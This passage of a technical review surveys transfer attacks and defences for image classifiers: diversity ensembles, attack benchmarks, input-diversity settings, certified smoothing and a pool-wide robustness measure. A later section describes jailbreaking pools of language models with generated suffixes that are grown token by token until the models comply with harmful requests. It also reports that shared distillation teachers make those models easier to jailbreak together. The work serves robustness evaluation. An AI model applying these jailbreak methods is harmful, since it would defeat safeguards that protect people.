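| All training data, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| Queries, 1% of the data | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| Queries, 25% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Queries, 50% | 42.6% | 22.7% |
| Queries, 75% | 39.2% | 17.6% |
| Queries, all the data | 25.9% | 14.7% |

Without queries, the ensemble gained almost nothing over the single network, and at most 4.4 points under any of the other attacks. It did up to 21.6 points worse when the attacker used queries. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the two were within three points of each other under the same momentum attack.

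Mahmood and colleagues could not adequately explain the losses on CIFAR-10. They compared an ensemble of three networks with a single network, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the diversity terms from that of averaging. An average of several networks may be a smoother function, which would make it easier for a surrogate to copy, but the study did not test this. The results do rule out that rewarding different wrong labels gives substantial protection against either attacker.

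Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 points on each dataset. Buffer Zones (BUZz), an exception on both datasets, is also an ensemble. Each member applies its own secret, fixed transformation to the image, and the ensemble rejects the image as adversarial unless all members agree. With eight members, it withstood 92.6% of the momentum attacks by the strongest attacker on CIFAR-10, counting rejected images as successes for the defence. Rejections also deprive the attacker of labels for training the surrogate. Clean accuracy fell by 17 points, so we cannot tell from these figures how much protection came from differences between members and how much from rejecting images readily.

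### How strong transfer attacks have become

The attacks in the 2020 study are now weak. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares more than a hundred methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows how often four of these attacks made a target model misclassify an image. The single-surrogate attacks used a ResNet-50, and the others combined a ResNet-50, a VGG-16, a MobileNet-v2 and an Inception v3.

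| Target | Momentum attack, one surrogate | Momentum attack, four surrogates | MBA, four surrogates | OPS, one surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5% | 32.2% | 53.7% | 90.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 28.1% | 65.3% | 82.1% | 96.3% |
| HGD (denoiser) | 17.9% | 63.0% | 90.8% | 98.1% |
| DiffPure (diffusion-based cleaning) | 13.3% | 20.6% | 24.8% | 88.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 31.4% | 36.7% | 69.4% |
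| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 43.4% | 48.6% | 60.9% |

Using four surrogates instead of one more than doubled the success of the plain momentum attack on both transformers. MBA increases the number of networks further by fine-tuning the surrogates once and sampling many slightly different networks from the result. But OPS did better than either on every target in the table with a single ResNet-50 as its surrogate. It combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. HGD, the denoiser behind the winning entry in the 2017 competition, failed on 98% of images under OPS.

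Wang and colleagues advise against giving all surrogates equal weight, because they say methods that adjust the weights or regularise the gradients do better. Their figures barely support this, since only one of the four methods they cite beat the equal-weight attack on average, by 0.3 points. The published averages also include the four surrogates. On the other nine targets, the averages are 52% for equal weights, 63% for MBA and 88% for OPS.

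The adversarially trained network's error rate varied least across attacks. It misclassified about 40–50% of images under nearly every attack. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, so much of this error is probably on images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking, still raised the rate to 70.8%.

Attackers who want one particular wrong label now often succeed too. L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to use, produced the chosen label on 42–94% of images across four transformer models, but on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network.

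The benchmark doesn't test any ensemble trained for diversity, so it offers only indirect evidence about DVERGE, TRS and LOTOS. Their published transfer results come from older attacks and would probably be lower under attacks as strong as OPS, but these data can't show by how much.

### An attack setting that can flatter a defence

Many transfer attacks use the input diversity of DI, which randomly resizes the image and pads it at a random position before taking the gradient at each step. Researchers usually leave this on because it helps attacks made on ordinary networks. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, June 2026) reported that it often weakens attacks made on adversarially trained networks.

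They attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks at a budget of 16, varying only the surrogate and whether they used input diversity. Input diversity raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with an adversarially trained surrogate. The drop ranged from 5 points on Inception v3 to 16 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

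Jiang and Chen suggest a trade-off between noise and bias as a possible explanation, but only as a candidate, because their simplified mathematical model does not describe the measured gradients well. Under this account, randomly resizing the images averages out noise in the gradient over the steps, but also moves the gradient away from its direction on the original image. An ordinary network has a noisy gradient, so the averaging helps more than the displacement hurts. An adversarially trained network has a smoother gradient and gains little from averaging, but its gradient moves about as far. In a test that separated resizing from shifting, the effect of resizing was about four times as large.

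The size of the effect also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, two robust surrogates lost 8.4 and 7.1 points with input diversity. The ordinary surrogate gained 3.9 points when the attacker applied input diversity at 40% of the steps, and almost nothing when the attacker applied it at every step. On CIFAR-100, the effect was at most 1.5 points, and the reversal disappeared.

If the target had been a defence under evaluation, its measured accuracy against attacks from the robust surrogate would have been 34.3% with input diversity on and 24.0% with it off, so the default setting would have made the defence look about ten points better. This matters particularly for adversarially trained ensembles, because robust models are often the best surrogates for attacking other robust models. A careful evaluator would choose a robust surrogate and might then accidentally weaken the attack by leaving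 input diversity on. Jiang and Chen did not test ensembles of surrogates, where input diversity could help some members and hurt others.

They also built a switch that turns input diversity on or off based on how consistent the surrogate's gradient is. It correctly predicted whether input diversity would help or hurt for seven new ImageNet surrogates, but for only three of seven on CIFAR-100, and they measured no advantage over knowing how the surrogate was trained. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the attack with and without input diversity and counting an image as safe only if it survives both.

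The choice of surrogate mattered more than the setting. Even with input diversity on, the robust surrogate outperformed the ordinary one, 65.7% to 58.6%.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the surrogate

A certificate avoids the choice of attack altogether. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine ensembles with randomised smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier gives the top label on at least a share $P$ of the copies, no change of Euclidean length up to

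$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $P = 90\%$, the radius is 0.64. In practice, sampling gives only an estimate of $P$, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

CEAR applies this to an ensemble of five networks as if it were one classifier. Each member learns from noisy images and from the softened label probabilities of a teacher network. The members differ because each trains with a different noise level, between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value. One version weights members by their certified accuracy on held-out images, while the other combines their outputs with a geometric median, which limits the influence of a few extreme members.

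The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each method labelled correctly and certified up to a given radius, with $\sigma = 1$. SWEEN is an earlier weighted ensemble of smoothed networks. Both CEAR rows use the weighted vote.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 42% | 23% | 11% | 3% |
| SWEEN | 43% | 26% | 16% | 6% |
| CEAR, same noise level for all members | 47% | 26% | 15% | 6% |
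| CEAR, different noise levels | 47% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Different noise levels added four to five points at the larger radii, which is direct evidence that this kind of variety helps. At $\sigma = 0.25$, they added two points at radius 0.5 but subtracted three at radius 0.

These radii are small compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 pixel values by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74 when pixel values are rescaled to 0–1. A certificate therefore needs a radius of about 1.75 to cover every such attack, and CEAR reached that radius for only 10% of images. The guarantee covers transfer attacks from any surrogate, but the certified accuracy is far below the accuracies that researchers measure with actual attacks.

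Sadig and colleagues also measured transfer by attacking one member at a time and recording the success rate across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit of 0.03, the rate was 60.1% for SWEEN and 46.0% for CEAR. With a Euclidean limit of 0.35, it was 45.3% for SWEEN and 16.8% for CEAR. The single smoothed network's 96.6% under the per-pixel limit is a white-box result, so it can't be fairly compared with these transfer rates.

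This again measures transfer between members. It doesn't test an outside surrogate or an attacker who targets all five members together. CEAR also adds noise when it classifies, partly to make gradients less useful to attackers, so some of the drop may come from gradient masking. Masking cannot affect the certificates, so they are the stronger evidence.

### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

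Transfer rates describe pairs of models. An attacker facing many separately deployed models may care more about how many different attacks are enough to compromise most of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a measure in October 2026. For a pool of $M$ models and one original input, let $V$ be a set of attacked inputs within the budget. The systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) of the pool is

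$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\big\{\,|V| \;:\; V \text{ compromises at least a share } 1-\delta \text{ of the models}\,\big\}.$$

A model counts as compromised if at least one input in $V$ fools it. If no set of attacks reaches the required share, SAR is 1 by definition.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker can fool each model in two pools of ten. In pool A, seven models share one weakness and the other three each have their own. In pool B, the models form two groups of five, and each group shares a different weakness. An attack exploits one weakness and fools all the models that have it, but no others.

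| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on each model alone | 100% | 100% |
| Average transfer between two models | 47% | 44% |
| Attacks needed for 70% of the pool | 1 (SAR 0.1) | 2 (SAR 0.2) |
| Attacks needed for the whole pool | 4 (SAR 0.4) | 2 (SAR 0.2) |

The transfer rates are almost the same, but pool A is easier to attack when the goal is to fool most of the models and harder when the goal is to fool all of them. A single transfer rate doesn't show this difference, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot SAR for a range of shares.

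Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so they estimate it with a greedy algorithm:

1. Search for one attacked input that fools as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Record the models it fools and remove them from the list.
3. If it fools none, attack a single remaining model instead, and drop that model if the attack fails.
4. Repeat until the required share has fallen, then divide the number of attacks by the size of the pool. If the list runs out first, return 1.

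The greedy algorithm can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack fools models 1 to 5, another fools 6 to 10, and a third fools 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. The first two together fool all ten models. The algorithm starts with the third because it fools six models, but then it still needs the other two, so it returns 0.3 instead of 0.2.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound this waste. If $k^*$ is the true minimum, $\tau$ the number of models to compromise, and each search finds an attack that fools at least a share $\alpha$ of the remaining models that the best attack would fool, the estimate $\hat k$ satisfies

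$$k^* \le \hat k \le \Big(1+\frac{\ln\tau}{\alpha}\Big)k^* .$$

For all ten models, the factor is 3.3 with perfect searches and 5.6 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Nobody can observe $\alpha$, so the bound cannot be used to certify any particular estimate. A weak attack makes a pool look more diverse than it is. The image attack, for example, runs PGD on the average loss of the remaining models, which can fail to fool some of them.

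### Digit classifiers and language models

On MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three pools of 20 classifiers. The least diverse pool contained identical small networks with different random seeds. The next also varied the training data, augmentation and regularisation, and the most diverse added different architectures, mostly convolutional. The most diverse pool had substantially higher SAR than the other two at a budget of 0.05 and stayed ahead at larger budgets. Some of this lead may come from architectures that are individually harder to fool, because SAR rises both when a model resists every attack and when it has a unique weakness.

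Another MNIST test controls for this better. The researchers took the 20 most diverse classifiers and trained them further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single teacher network. Attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before, but far fewer attacks were needed to compromise 85% of the pool, because learning from a common teacher had made the classifiers' weaknesses more alike.

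They then tested language models, where an attack is text added to a harmful request. A model counts as compromised if a separate classifier judges its reply harmful. The attack starts with suffixes from a generator trained to write them, then extends each suffix one token at a time, keeping those most likely to make all the remaining models comply.

One pool had six models, five Qwen and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. Both pools trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give the Claude version as 4.6 in their abstract and main results but 4.5 in their introduction and parts of the appendix. The table shows average SAR over 100 harmful requests.

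| Pool | Share to compromise | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | All | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| 6 models | Half | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.168 |
| 8 models | All | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| 8 models | Half | 0.255 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

Breaking all six models in the smaller pool took 3.3 attacks on average before the extra training and 1.7 after it. The final figure for breaking half of that pool was 0.168, close to the minimum of 1/6, so one attack was nearly always enough. Text from the DeepSeek-R1 teacher caused most of the loss of robustness in the pool of eight, while text from the Claude teacher caused most of it in the pool of six.

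The language-model results don't isolate the effect of sharing a teacher, because further training can also weaken each model's refusals, which lowers SAR even if the models' weaknesses stay different. In a test on ten smaller models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% and SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, so individual weakening probably explains only part of the change. A comparison pool in which every model learned from a different teacher would separate the two causes.

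SAR also differs from an ensemble test because it lets the attacker use different inputs for different models, while an ensemble gives one answer to one input. A majority vote fails when a single input fools more than half of the members. The main attacks behind these estimates also had access to the models in the pool, so a low SAR shows that the models share weaknesses, but not that an outsider with a surrogate would find them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured existing pools and pools that shared a teacher. They did not train any pool with a diversity term, so their results do not show whether such training raises SAR.

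### What a sound transfer test must include

- The attack targets the ensemble's final answer and comes from surrogates outside the ensemble. Researchers report transfer between members separately, for every pair, because an average can hide two members that fail together.
- The surrogates include ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and ensembles trained with the same defence, which were much more effective than ordinary surrogates against DVERGE.
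- At least one surrogate learns from the defence's own answers, with a stated number of queries and a stated share of the training data.
- The attacks include current single-surrogate methods and attacks on several surrogates together, each with and without input diversity. An image counts as safe only if the ensemble withstands every version.
- The baselines are an ordinary ensemble and an adversarially trained ensemble of the same size and architecture, plus a single network with similar training compute. Without them, nobody can tell whether a gain comes from the diversity term.
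- The results state the norm, the budget and the clean error, and give the uncertainty over images and over repeated training runs. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving attacked images as ordinary image files before testing, because rounding the pixel values can change the result, and reporting how much computation each attack needs.
- A strong white-box attack on all members together accompanies the transfer test. If it succeeds less often than a transfer attack at the same budget, gradient masking is the likely reason, and the white-box figure is too flattering.
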